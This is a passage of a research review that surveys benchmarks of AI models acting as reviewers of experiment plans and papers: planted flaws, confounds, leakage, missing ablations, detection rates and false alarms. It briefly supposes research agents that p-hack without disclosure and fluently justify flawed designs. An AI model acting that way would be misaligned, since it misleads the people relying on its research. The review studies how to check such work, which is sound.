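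Other excuses rely on features that are usually signs of good research. One model identified a small leak of information from captions in a tampered proposal, but chose that proposal because the leak was "explicitly disclosed", whereas the original left the procedure unspecified. Disclosing a leak helps readers find it but doesn't make the result any less inflated. Another model chose a tampered proposal because it followed "common practice" in its field, and treated the original's less standard approach as a source of confounding. Models also repeated the tampered text's own justification for its design. In the invented example, that would be the remark about learning each combination equally well.

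The benchmark may encourage some of these mistakes. When a paper omits a detail of its method, the original proposal omits it too, so an edit that fills the gap makes the flawed version more detailed than the original. In ordinary review, it is often sensible to prefer the more specific plan. But research agents write fluent justifications for whatever they do, so a reviewer that accepts a justification because it sounds reasonable is a poor check on them.

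A few errors came from relying on memory. In one, the model said it recalled the original paper, misquoted it, and chose the tampered version because it matched the misquotation. Ebadian and colleagues do not report how often each kind of error occurs, so we can't tell from these examples which kind is most common.

### Telling the model what to look for

If models often notice a flaw but give it too little weight, pointing them towards it should help. Ebadian and colleagues tested this on 896 pairs of proposals that at least one of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed. They told Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one proposal in each pair contained a deliberate flaw and asked which proposal it was. Both did better than when asked which proposal was sounder. Also telling them the type of flaw, such as a confounded comparison, produced the largest further gain for both.

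Another version gave the model separate critiques of each proposal, sorted into critical, notable and minor concerns, without revealing that either proposal contained a planted flaw. The critiques also improved results, especially for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 did best with the critiques and both hints, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing more once it knew the type of flaw.

Only the critiques would be available in a real review, because nobody knows in advance whether a proposal is flawed or in what way. A reviewer without the hint could work through a checklist of flaw types, such as confounds and leakage. But the hint in this experiment was always true, and every pair contained exactly one planted flaw, so a model that became more suspicious could not raise a false alarm about a sound experiment. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many false positives a checklist would produce.

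More reasoning also helps. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, accuracy rose as models used more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), though the gains shrank at higher levels. The choice of model mattered more. Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most other models at their best settings.

### Judging one proposal at a time

A reviewer usually sees one plan, without a nearly identical sound version beside it. Ebadian and colleagues therefore had models rate each proposal separately for soundness, from 0 to 100. Each model rated each proposal three times, and a pair counted as correct if the original had a higher average than the flawed version. Guessing would score 50%, as it does for per-order accuracy.

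When models scored the two designs in a pair separately, every model did worse than its per-order accuracy in direct comparison, by 4 to 19 points. Opus 5 again scored highest, at 68.8%, followed closely by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%. Opus 4.6 dropped least, probably because separate scoring removes the order effects that had lowered its accuracy. Each model often solved different pairs with the two methods, and the correlations between them were only 0.17 to 0.26. Scoring guides written for each item did not close the accuracy gap.

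Even 68.8% overstates how well Opus 5 could screen proposals, because a reviewer has to approve or reject each plan, not just rank it against a matched version. If the scores of sound and flawed proposals follow normal distributions with the same spread and means *d* standard deviations apart, a randomly chosen sound proposal outscores a randomly chosen flawed one with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to 0.688 gives *d* ≈ 0.69. With the cut-off halfway between the means, the reviewer would classify a share Φ(*d*/2) of each group correctly, or about 64%, and would wrongly flag the other 36% of sound proposals. If one proposal in five were flawed, fewer than a third of its flags would be right. The true figures are probably worse, because the two proposals in a pair share a topic and most of their text, which makes them easier to rank than unrelated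 proposals. On the other hand, the benchmark deliberately leaves out easy flaws, so the reviewer may do better on proposals that include them.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could classify experimental plans as high or low in soundness. The plans came from 1,099 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, and a model had reduced each paper to a hypothesis and an experimental plan without results. The reference labels came from ICLR reviewers' soundness scores. A paper counted as sound if its average score was at least 3 and unsound if it was at most 2. The benchmark excluded papers on which the reviewers disagreed widely.

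With a standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals on average. With a stricter prompt, where they had to choose "low" unless the plan was clearly rigorous, they approved about 20% of the unsound proposals but only 36% of the sound ones.

| Model | Unsound rejected, standard prompt | Sound approved, standard prompt | Unsound rejected, strict prompt | Sound approved, strict prompt |
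|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 89.1% | 35.9% |
| Mean of 12 models | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |

With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 looks far more careful than Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 with the strict prompt does about as well as GPT-5.4 with the standard one. Much of the difference between them is how readily they approve a plan, which can change a lot with the wording of the prompt. The strict prompt, which made Opus 4.6 a more balanced reviewer, made GPT-5.4 useless because it rejected every plan.

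The labels came from ICLR reviewers who had read whole papers and may have marked some down for poor results that no plan could reveal. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 65% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound. However, the prompt defined the "low" class partly as a "weak scientific contribution" with a vague or trivial hypothesis, so the models were not judging methodology alone.

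Ho and colleagues found no sign that training models to be agreeable makes them approve too many proposals, though they tested only one case. A version of Qwen3.5 without that training rejected 19.0% of the unsound proposals, and the version with it rejected 19.2%.

Models catch gross errors. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Confounds are harder to catch because every part of the plan can look normal. One proposal that the models wrongly approved described a speech system that trains on sound and video but runs on sound alone, which should take fewer computing resources than running a system that needs both. The plan didn't measure resource use, and only one of its three experiments compared the system with a sound-only model of equal size. In the other two, a gain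 could come from the extra parameters. GPT-5.4 pointed out both gaps but still approved the plan. ICLR's reviewers had criticised the corresponding paper for unfair comparisons.

Ebadian and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a test built from real submissions with no planted flaws. Ho and colleagues also rely on a handful of examples here, and they present the explanation as a hypothesis.

### How reliable are the labels?

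An answer marked wrong in *Tampered ML* is a mistake only if the planted flaw makes the experiment worse. To check this, Ebadian and colleagues had 92 people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs. Reviewers first chose the sounder version without knowing which was the original, then learned what the edit was and judged whether the flaw was real and serious. The sample deliberately included many pairs that the strongest models had gotten wrong.

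| Top models correct in both orders | Pairs in the benchmark | Pairs reviewed | Validator chose the original before the reveal | Judged valid after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 290 | 79 | 51% | 66% |
| 1 of 3 | 229 | 43 | 60% | 74% |
| 2 of 3 | 376 | 47 | 64% | 94% |
| 3 of 3 | 963 | 41 | 66% | 93% |

Weighting each row by its share of the benchmark gives an estimate that 86% of pairs are valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. Validity is lowest where the models did worst, so some of their apparent errors are defensible answers. The three models in the table (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7) average 69% both-orders accuracy. If the reviewed pairs are typical of their rows, restricting the benchmark to valid pairs would raise that average only to about 74%, so most of the errors are real.

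In most of the pairs that failed validation, the edit changed the method, but the validator didn't agree that it made the experiment clearly worse. The invented example about combinations of skills could provoke this objection. The original version holds the total at 90,000 examples, but this lets a second factor vary, because each combination gets 1,000 examples when 90 remain and 1,800 when 50 remain. As in many real disputes about confounds, which version is better depends on whether the researchers worry more about the total amount of data or about practice on each combination.

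The estimate of 86% may also be somewhat high. Validators initially preferred the tampered version in 73 pairs, but judged 63% of those pairs valid after reading the description of the flaw. Some had probably overlooked a real problem, and others may have deferred to an explanation they knew was the official answer. Only one person reviewed each pair, so it is unknown how often a second validator would have disagreed. Also, 82 of the 210 pairs came from outside the final benchmark, because Ebadian and colleagues wanted pairs that suited the validators' expertise.

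Claude models did nearly all of the construction, with Opus 4.6 extracting the experiments, writing the flaws and running most of the checks. The benchmark therefore contains only flaws that Opus 4.6 could think of and recognise. This doesn't seem to have given Opus 4.6 an advantage when it took the test, since it chose the original over the flawed version in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. It was much more reliable at planning a flaw and explaining why it was one than at rejecting the same flaw in a finished proposal, so an agent's ability to describe good methodology is weak evidence that it will review well.

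The benchmark has no human score comparable to the models' scores. Validators chose the original in 59% of the pairs before the reveal, but they could answer "unclear", and their sample was weighted towards hard pairs. They also had help that the models lacked in the main test, because they knew that one version contained a flaw and the interface highlighted the differences. The 59% figure still suggests that these judgements are hard for people with graduate training too.

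A related benchmark, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), does compare models with people. It uses experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research, limited to 92 pairs on which the preference was strong. Another researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

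Part of the researchers' lead comes from how Baig and colleagues chose the pairs. They kept only pairs where researchers were strongly confident in their preference after discussing it with a colleague, and where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. The researchers were also judging which project was better overall, including whether its approach was promising, rather than looking for a planted flaw. Opus 5's results on the two benchmarks are compatible, because a model can spot confounds in plans well and still disagree with researchers about which plans are worth carrying out.

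## How many errors do AI reviewers find in finished papers?

A finished paper gives a reviewer more to check than a plan does, because its numbers, equations and conclusions can contradict one another. Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers notice such contradictions by planting 357 errors in 30 preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The preprints appeared after the models' training cutoffs, so no model could spot an error by remembering the original text. There were four types of error, each planted at three levels of severity.

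| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A table total is slightly off | 290,000 galaxies in the abstract, 29,000 in the body | Percentages add up to 115% |
| Mathematics | Wrong sign on a minor term | A product in place of a sum | A formula adds quantities with different units |
| Citations | A quoted figure changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | A cited observation becomes a simulation | The cited conclusion is reversed |
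| General | A typo | The methods conflict with the results | The abstract contradicts the body |

Each paper had one clean copy and three copies with up to four planted errors each. A panel of three models from different developers read every review and decided by majority vote which of the errors it identified. One of the researchers judged 132 of these cases without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

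Three models reviewed the papers with two prompts. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one gave 978 lines of instructions for checking a paper. Claude Opus 4.7 also worked inside Claude Code, where it could run code and download other papers.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
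|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short prompt, GPT-5.5's error detection rate was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in both fields. The long prompt narrowed the gap to 24 points in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning, mainly by helping the weaker models.

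Zubeldia and colleagues also built their own reviewer, Skepthical, which found 70.6% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 76.7% of those in the machine learning papers. It combines models from three developers and has separate modules that check equations with computer algebra, recalculate numbers in code and compare claims with the cited papers. In astrophysics, Skepthical beat GPT-5.5 with the long prompt by nine percentage points, a statistically significant difference. GPT-5.5 led by four points in machine learning, but that difference was not statistically significant.

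Publicly available reviewers did worse. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 40.7% of the astrophysics errors, and two open models fine-tuned for reviewing found less than 3% in either field. Those two are much smaller than the other models, so their low scores may not be due to their training.

### What instructions and tools add

Much of the long prompt's benefit comes from naming the kinds of error to look for. A 471-word prompt that did little else raised GPT-5.5's detection rate to 76.1% in machine learning and to 68.9% in astrophysics, where it beat both of the other prompts. Skepthical beat this version by less than two points in both fields. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while a single model cost around 50 cents and took one or two minutes.

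The clean copies help answer whether a checklist makes a reviewer raise more false alarms, which Ebadian and colleagues' hints left open. In astrophysics, 1% to 9% of the single models' flags on clean papers were false with the one-sentence prompt, compared with 17% to 27% with the 471-word checklist and 3% to 6% with the long instructions. In machine learning, both of the longer prompts produced 11% to 23% false flags, compared with 4% to 9% for the short one.

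Giving Opus 4.7 tools through Claude Code helped it find errors only when it used them. With the short prompt, it read the paper and replied without using the tools, and it found fewer errors than in a single call without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts on the astrophysics papers. The share of errors it found there was 12 percentage points higher for numerical errors and 16 points higher for mathematical errors than in a single call with the same instructions. The tools made no significant difference on the machine-learning papers, which contain fewer equations.

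Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers but never did. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did about as well as Skepthical without opening the cited papers, probably because their training had covered that literature.

Compulsory checks still miss errors in anything the system doesn't select. Skepthical's astrophysics reviews caught 31 mathematical errors, but its mathematics module identified only 7 of them. Models reading the whole paper found most of the rest.

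### Severity and false alarms

When the two small open models are excluded, the reviewers found blatant errors more often than subtle ones in every category. For citations, the average detection rate in astrophysics was 9% for subtle errors and 24% for blatant ones. In machine learning, the rates were 22% and 52%.

The reviewers found clear general errors less often than either subtle or blatant ones. In machine learning, they found 71% of the subtle errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. In astrophysics, they found 54%, 41% and 69%. The subtle errors include typos and repeated words, which are easy to spot. The clear ones include methods that conflict with the results and references to evidence that the paper doesn't contain. These clear errors are among the closest in this benchmark to a fault in an experiment, and on average the reviewers missed more than half of them.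 However, each percentage is based on only 15 planted errors, and the averages include weak models with weak prompts.

On the clean copies, 2.8% of Skepthical's flags in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning were false. Half of all false alarms were about mathematics. When the larger models flagged mathematical errors, they were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general flags.

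The 3% figure is weak evidence of how often a reviewer is right to suspect a confound. Before the judges saw the flags, another model had removed any that were tentative or open to interpretation, as complaints about confounds often are. Pairs of judges also agreed much less about false alarms (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58 for general flags) than about detections (at least 0.90). No human checked the verdicts on false alarms.

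### Errors that invalidate a claim

*FLAWS* uses only errors meant to invalidate a paper's central claim, whereas many of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted would leave the conclusion intact. Two models planted the errors by rewriting passages in papers accepted by ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. This produced 713 test cases, each pairing a paper with an error. The reviewing model had to quote the passages most likely to contain a serious error and rank them. GPT-5, the best of five models from 2025, ranked the right passage in its top ten for 39.1% of the errors and in its top three for 19.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had planted 448 of the errors, found 19.8% in its top ten.

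These rates are well below the best ones in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, but they come from older models that had to quote the exact passage. The gap therefore doesn't show that serious errors are harder to find.

Models of the same period did somewhat better on errors that had led authors to withdraw their papers. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, OpenAI's o3 found the error that led to the withdrawal in about half of 245 papers when it could report up to five problems per paper. On average, two AI judges agreed that about 30% of the problems it reported were real.

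A newer system does much better on real mathematical errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT, a collection by Son and colleagues of errors that authors had acknowledged. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), while the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), using the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

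PAT divides a paper into overlapping segments and gives more computing time to the harder ones. Separate reviewing agents examine each segment with the whole paper as context, and another agent merges their reports and removes duplicates. In one case, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of linear maps, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

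PAT was scored on only 29 errors, so the 95% interval around its score runs from about 74% to 96%. The best model in Son and colleagues' original study found 21.1% of the errors in the whole collection. That figure is not comparable with PAT's, because the whole collection also includes duplicated figures and other kinds of error. Son and colleagues' grader also required a close match to the listed error, whereas Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description.

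PAT's final stage also uses Google search, which could turn up a public retraction notice. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* withheld web search from its models for this reason. Jayaram and colleagues did not measure PAT's false-positive rate on these papers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% on these errors but only 12% on the astrophysics papers with the short prompt, another sign that scores from different benchmarks are not comparable.

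Another difference between mathematical errors and confounds is that a reviewer can refute a false theorem on paper with a counterexample, but usually needs another run of the experiment to find out whether a confound explains a result.

A broader version of PAT, which authors could use before submitting to ICML 2026, also looks for confounding factors and missing comparisons. Of the 733 authors who answered a survey, 31% said they had run new experiments because of its review. The survey doesn't show how many of these experiments addressed a confound or changed a conclusion. Authors who found the tool useful may also have been more likely to respond.

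### Do these detection rates apply to confounds?

Most of the errors in these benchmarks make a paper contradict itself, its sources or mathematics, but a confounded paper can be free of such contradictions. In the invented image classifier experiment, the paper might truthfully report in one place that the new method got 50 tuning runs and in another that the baseline got 5, and every number in the results table can be right. The reviewer has to connect the two facts and see that the unequal tuning undermines the conclusion.

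Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments because there is generally no clear right answer about such faults. If a paper doesn't report the number of tuning runs, the reviewer also has to notice that it is missing, and Litvak found that every system he tested struggled with omissions.

One benchmark, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), does include faults in experiments. The researchers planted dozens of errors in each of 74 papers from eight fields, and ran the strongest models on 24 of those papers. The best reviewer was OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary of its definitions and claims. With GPT-5.5, it found 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 given the whole paper and a single prompt.

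| Type of error | GPT-5.5, single prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning in a proof | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local change to an equation | 45.8% | 47.3% |

Experimental errors were the easiest type for OpenAIReview to find. This category covers reversed causality, misread results and p-hacking, but not confounded comparisons. The planted p-hacking is also visible in the text. In one example, the paper says that it reports the best of several runs with different random seeds, which a research agent that p-hacks may not disclose.

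The way Nguyen and colleagues selected errors probably also makes them easier to find. Another model kept a planted error only if the surrounding text contradicted it or the altered passage revealed a methodological flaw on its own. This rule excludes flaws that a reader can only suspect. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the remaining errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid, including 9 of the 10 experimental ones.

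Combining the reviews of six models raised recall to 83.3%. It would also combine their false positives, which the benchmark doesn't count. User votes on a public version of OpenAIReview, running on the older Claude Opus 4.6, give a rough idea of how common false positives are. Users disliked 283 of the 690 comments they voted on, and a model classed 109 of those 283 as false positives. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so the overall rate could be quite different.

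### When the reasoning is faulty

The most pessimistic result comes from *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025). Dycke and Gurevych treat a paper as a chain in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support a main finding. A confound breaks the link between results and conclusions.

Dycke and Gurevych had a model extract the chain of reasoning from each of 133 AI papers and introduce an error into one step. The model could turn a correlation into a causal claim, add an unsupported result to a conclusion, or weaken a result but leave the conclusion unchanged. This produced 391 flawed versions. For comparison, they also made 540 versions with harmless changes to the spelling, grammar or layout.

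They then measured how each edit changed the reviews. A reviewer that noticed the faulty reasoning should comment more on soundness, make fewer positive remarks and give a lower score. For each of these measures, let *D*<sub>flawed</sub> be the average change after a damaging edit, *D*<sub>harmless</sub> the average change after a harmless one, and *s* the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. The strength of the reaction is

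*z* = |*D*<sub>flawed</sub> − *D*<sub>harmless</sub>| / *s*.

None of the dozen reviewers tested, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, showed a statistically significant reaction to the flaw on any of the three measures. Averaged over those measures, *z* was at most 0.13. An artificial reviewer that always added a comment about the flaw and lowered its score reached 1.70, so the method can detect a strong reaction.

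The test may miss a weaker effect, because the reviews varied a lot even when nothing important had changed. After a harmless edit, a new review shared only 27% to 57% of its points with the old one, depending on the reviewer. The test also doesn't measure whether a review names the planted flaw. If a review replaced a complaint about missing baselines with one about the false causal claim, all three measures might stay the same. Some of the planted flaws were also slight, such as changing a claim that a method outperforms earlier methods to say that it outperforms all existing ones. The result shows that faulty reasoning barely changed the overall verdict, which matters if an editor relies on the score, but it doesn't show that the reviewers overlooked every flaw.

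Newer models find many errors of this kind when asked to look for problems. The experimental errors in Nguyen and colleagues' study also include reversed causal claims and misread results, and GPT-5.5 found 67% of experimental errors even with a single prompt. But the comparison with Dycke and Gurevych's study is confounded, because the models, instructions and scoring all differ. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, changing only the prompt raised one model's detection rate by 40 percentage points. Asking for errors instead of a general review may therefore explain as much of the improvement since 2025 as better models do. Researchers could separate the two effects by running the newest models on Dycke and Gurevych's papers with both kinds of prompt and checking whether each review names the flaw.

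### Leakage inferred from a paper alone

In April 2026, *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) showed that a model can sometimes recognise an experimental flaw that the paper under review never mentions. Varga gave six models a 2021 paper about a system that lets people signal to rescue drones with gestures. The paper reports about 99% accuracy at distinguishing ten gestures, using data from only six people, with 90% of the samples for training and 10% for testing.

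If the authors split the video frames at random, as Varga thinks most likely, all six people would appear in both the training and test sets. This is data leakage between subjects, because the classifier can learn how each person stands and moves and is then tested on the same people. The size of the test set supports this explanation. If the six people contributed about equally, holding out one of them would set aside around 17% of the data, not 10%. The 99% figure may be accurate for new frames of these six people, but a rescue drone has to work with people who weren't in the training data. The flaw is therefore a mismatch between the design and the claim, as it is with a confound.

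All six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, concluded that the training and test data were not independent. They cited the nearly perfect results and the training and test curves, which rose almost together. Both are warning signs, but an easy task could produce them too.

The case shows that a paper can contain enough evidence for a model to infer leakage, but not how often models would do so, because Varga chose a paper he already considered flawed. His prompt also directed the models to the evaluation protocol, learning curves and table of classification errors, and asked whether the results were free from leakage. A reviewer that suspected leakage in every small dataset would have given the same answer.

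The agreement among the six models is weaker evidence than it seems, since they all received the same leading question and may have learned the same rules of thumb in training. Varga could have tested for false alarms by asking the same question about a similar paper that kept each person's data entirely in either the training or the test set. To estimate recall, he would have needed many flawed papers and a prompt that didn't mention leakage.

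## Do AI reviewers notice a missing control or ablation?

The drone paper that Varga tested contained clues to its flaw, such as nearly perfect scores on data from six people. But a missing control may leave no clue, so the reviewer has to work out which experiment the conclusion needs and then notice that the paper doesn't include it.

Suppose a research agent makes three changes to the standard way of training an image classifier. It uses a new loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), filters out blurry training images and trains for twice as long. Accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, and the agent writes that the new loss function improves accuracy by six points. But it reports only these two results, so any one of the changes, or a combination of them, could explain the gain.

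| Experiment | Reported | If the loss causes the gain | If longer training causes it | If either one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| All three changes | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| All except the new loss | not run | 70% | 76% | 76% |
| All except the filter | not run | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| All except longer training | not run | 76% | 70% | 76% |

Turning each of the three changes on or off gives 2³ = 8 configurations, and the agent ran two. The most important missing ablation for its claim is the run without the new loss. Even the three ablations in the table can mislead. If either the new loss or the longer training is enough to produce the improvement, removing any single change won't reduce it, and all three changes will look useless. Only a run without both the new loss and the longer training would show that they matter.

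To ask for the missing run, a reviewer has to find all three changes, which may be in different parts of the paper. The reviewer also has to notice that the claim credits only one of them and check that no appendix contains the ablation. The agent would not have needed the ablations if it had claimed only that the whole recipe beats the standard one.

### Errors made by deleting text

Litvak's 100 planted errors include deletions as well as altered sentences. One deletion removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis (a study that combines earlier results) requires. He drew up a list of 62 types of error, from statistical mistakes to unsupported causal claims, and planted ten errors in each of his ten psychology papers. Between March and June 2026 he ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A language model then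 judged which comments matched a planted error.

| System | Errors caught, out of 100 | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
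| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 errors, and adding the commercial tools brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the benefit of pooling comes from using different models. Refine.ink caught more of the errors that the best single model missed than any other system did, but it cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

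Pooling also produces a lot to read. The systems in the table made more than 3,600 comments on ten papers. Many presumably overlap, and Litvak didn't count how many were false alarms.

All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. For one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data) and its assurance that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these statements, a reader can't tell whether the authors measured ten outcomes and reported only the best one.

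All seven missed errors were deletions, but Litvak's paper doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so it's unclear how strongly this suggests that deletions are harder to catch. If they were no harder to catch than other errors, the chance that all seven misses would be deletions is less than 1% if 50 of the 100 errors were deletions, and about 20% if 80 were.

Litvak spot-checked the planted errors and a few of the judge's decisions but did not check all 100 errors by hand, and he acknowledges that a few may be invalid. His results may not carry over from psychology to machine learning, where preregistration is rare and a reviewer would have less reason to expect a statement about it. His deletions also differ from a missing ablation because they remove the description of something the researchers did without changing the experiment.

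### Why deletions are hard to spot

Models in 2025 had trouble spotting deletions even when they could see the original text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers missing, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. A model could list every deletion by repeating the whole original, so the benchmark used the F1 score, which penalises listing items that weren't deleted. F1 is 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), where *p* is precision and *r* is recall.

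The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%. On the code changes, no model scored above 40%, although a simple program that compares two files line by line would get everything right. Longer reasoning helped a little but added an average of 8,000 tokens, on inputs of about 5,000 tokens.

For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines. All three models they tested this way scored nearly 99.5% on the poems, including GPT-4.1-mini, which had scored 30.2% on deletions from poems. This comparison is confounded because a line from *Harry Potter* stands out in a poem even to a reader who hasn't seen the original. Inserting lines in the style of the poem would have been a fairer control.

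Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a language model's input influences its next step. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing in the input to attend to. When they put a marker that read "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the code changes rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. That fits the hypothesis, but the marker also reveals where each gap is, which would help any reader.

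A current model that can run code could solve this task by comparing the files. But a reviewer has no complete version of the paper to compare with. In the image-classifier example, the reviewer has to work out from the claim what experiments are needed, which takes knowledge of research methods as well as careful reading.

### Proposing the right ablation

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) directly tests whether models notice missing ablations. One of its two tasks uses 350 ICLR submissions from 2023 to 2025 for which at least one reviewer had asked for a specific ablation. A model reads the whole paper and proposes up to two missing ablations. Three of the tested models then vote on whether each proposal matches a reviewer's request. To match, a proposal must target the same component and, if the reviewer specified a change, make the same change. The other task uses 83 published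 papers cut off after the method section. The model proposes up to five ablations, and its score depends on how many of them the paper's authors ran.

GPT-5.4 did best on both tasks. It was also one of the three judges, but a match needed a majority vote, so it could not pass its own proposals alone.

| | Ablations that reviewers requested | Ablations that authors ran |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals allowed | 2 | 5 |
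| Recall | 37% | 52% |
| Precision | 31% | 35% |

Abramovich and Chechik's 45% figure is the model's average recall on two tasks: planning ablations (52%) and reviewing papers for missing ones (37%). It therefore overstates how many missing ablations the model found. The gap between the tasks doesn't show that reviewing is harder than planning, because the model had five attempts at planning and only two at reviewing.

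The requests are a reasonable standard, since authors accepted them as valid in 41 of the 50 papers that Abramovich and Chechik checked, though some authors may have agreed just to please a reviewer. The 31% precision is also better than it looks, because more than half of the papers have only one requested ablation. A model that proposes two different ablations for such a paper can be right about at most one.

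A proposal that matches no request may still be a good idea. Abramovich and Chechik checked this only for the task based on authors' ablations. In that task, 58 of GPT-5.4's 105 proposals matched an ablation the authors had run, another 7 were valuable additions, and the remaining 40 were neither. Incomplete answer lists therefore explain only a small part of the low precision there.

Ten doctoral students predicted authors' ablations much better than GPT-5.4, with an F1 score of 0.66 against 0.43. But each student chose just one paper from a set of 15, probably on a familiar topic. Abramovich and Chechik report no human score for finding the ablations that reviewers requested. A second human reviewer might ask for different ablations from the first, so 37% could be closer to human performance than it seems.

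The test is easier than ordinary review because the prompt tells the model that ablations are missing, and every paper has at least one gap that a reviewer noticed. The results therefore don't show whether a model would raise the issue unprompted, or how often it would demand ablations that a paper doesn't need. The panel of models that did the matching also agreed only moderately with human judgments on this task (a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

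Models were better at proposing to remove a component than to replace it. For replacements, they often suggested changing a hyperparameter instead of swapping out a central part of the method. In the image-classifier example, a model would suggest trying several strengths of the blur filter but not testing the old loss function.

Models can design a fairly good ablation once someone has named the component to test. *AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models a summary of a language-processing paper and the name of one component. Experts rated the designs from 1 to 5 for importance, soundness and consistency with the paper. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, compared with 4.80 for designs by human experts. An automated judge scored the two sets of designs almost the same, so it missed a difference that the expert raters saw.

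### A specific finding or a stock remark?

A reviewer can write "The paper needs more ablations" without having understood the method, because it is true of many machine-learning papers. For the image classifier, a useful reviewer would point out that the gain might come from longer training and ask for a run with the longer training but the old loss.

Some benchmarks give credit for vague criticisms. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, planted 1,000 limitations of 11 types, including missing ablation studies, in language-processing papers. They told each model which aspect of the paper to examine, such as its experimental design, and counted a success if one of its top three criticisms was of the right type. GPT-4o succeeded on 52% of the papers and humans on 86%.

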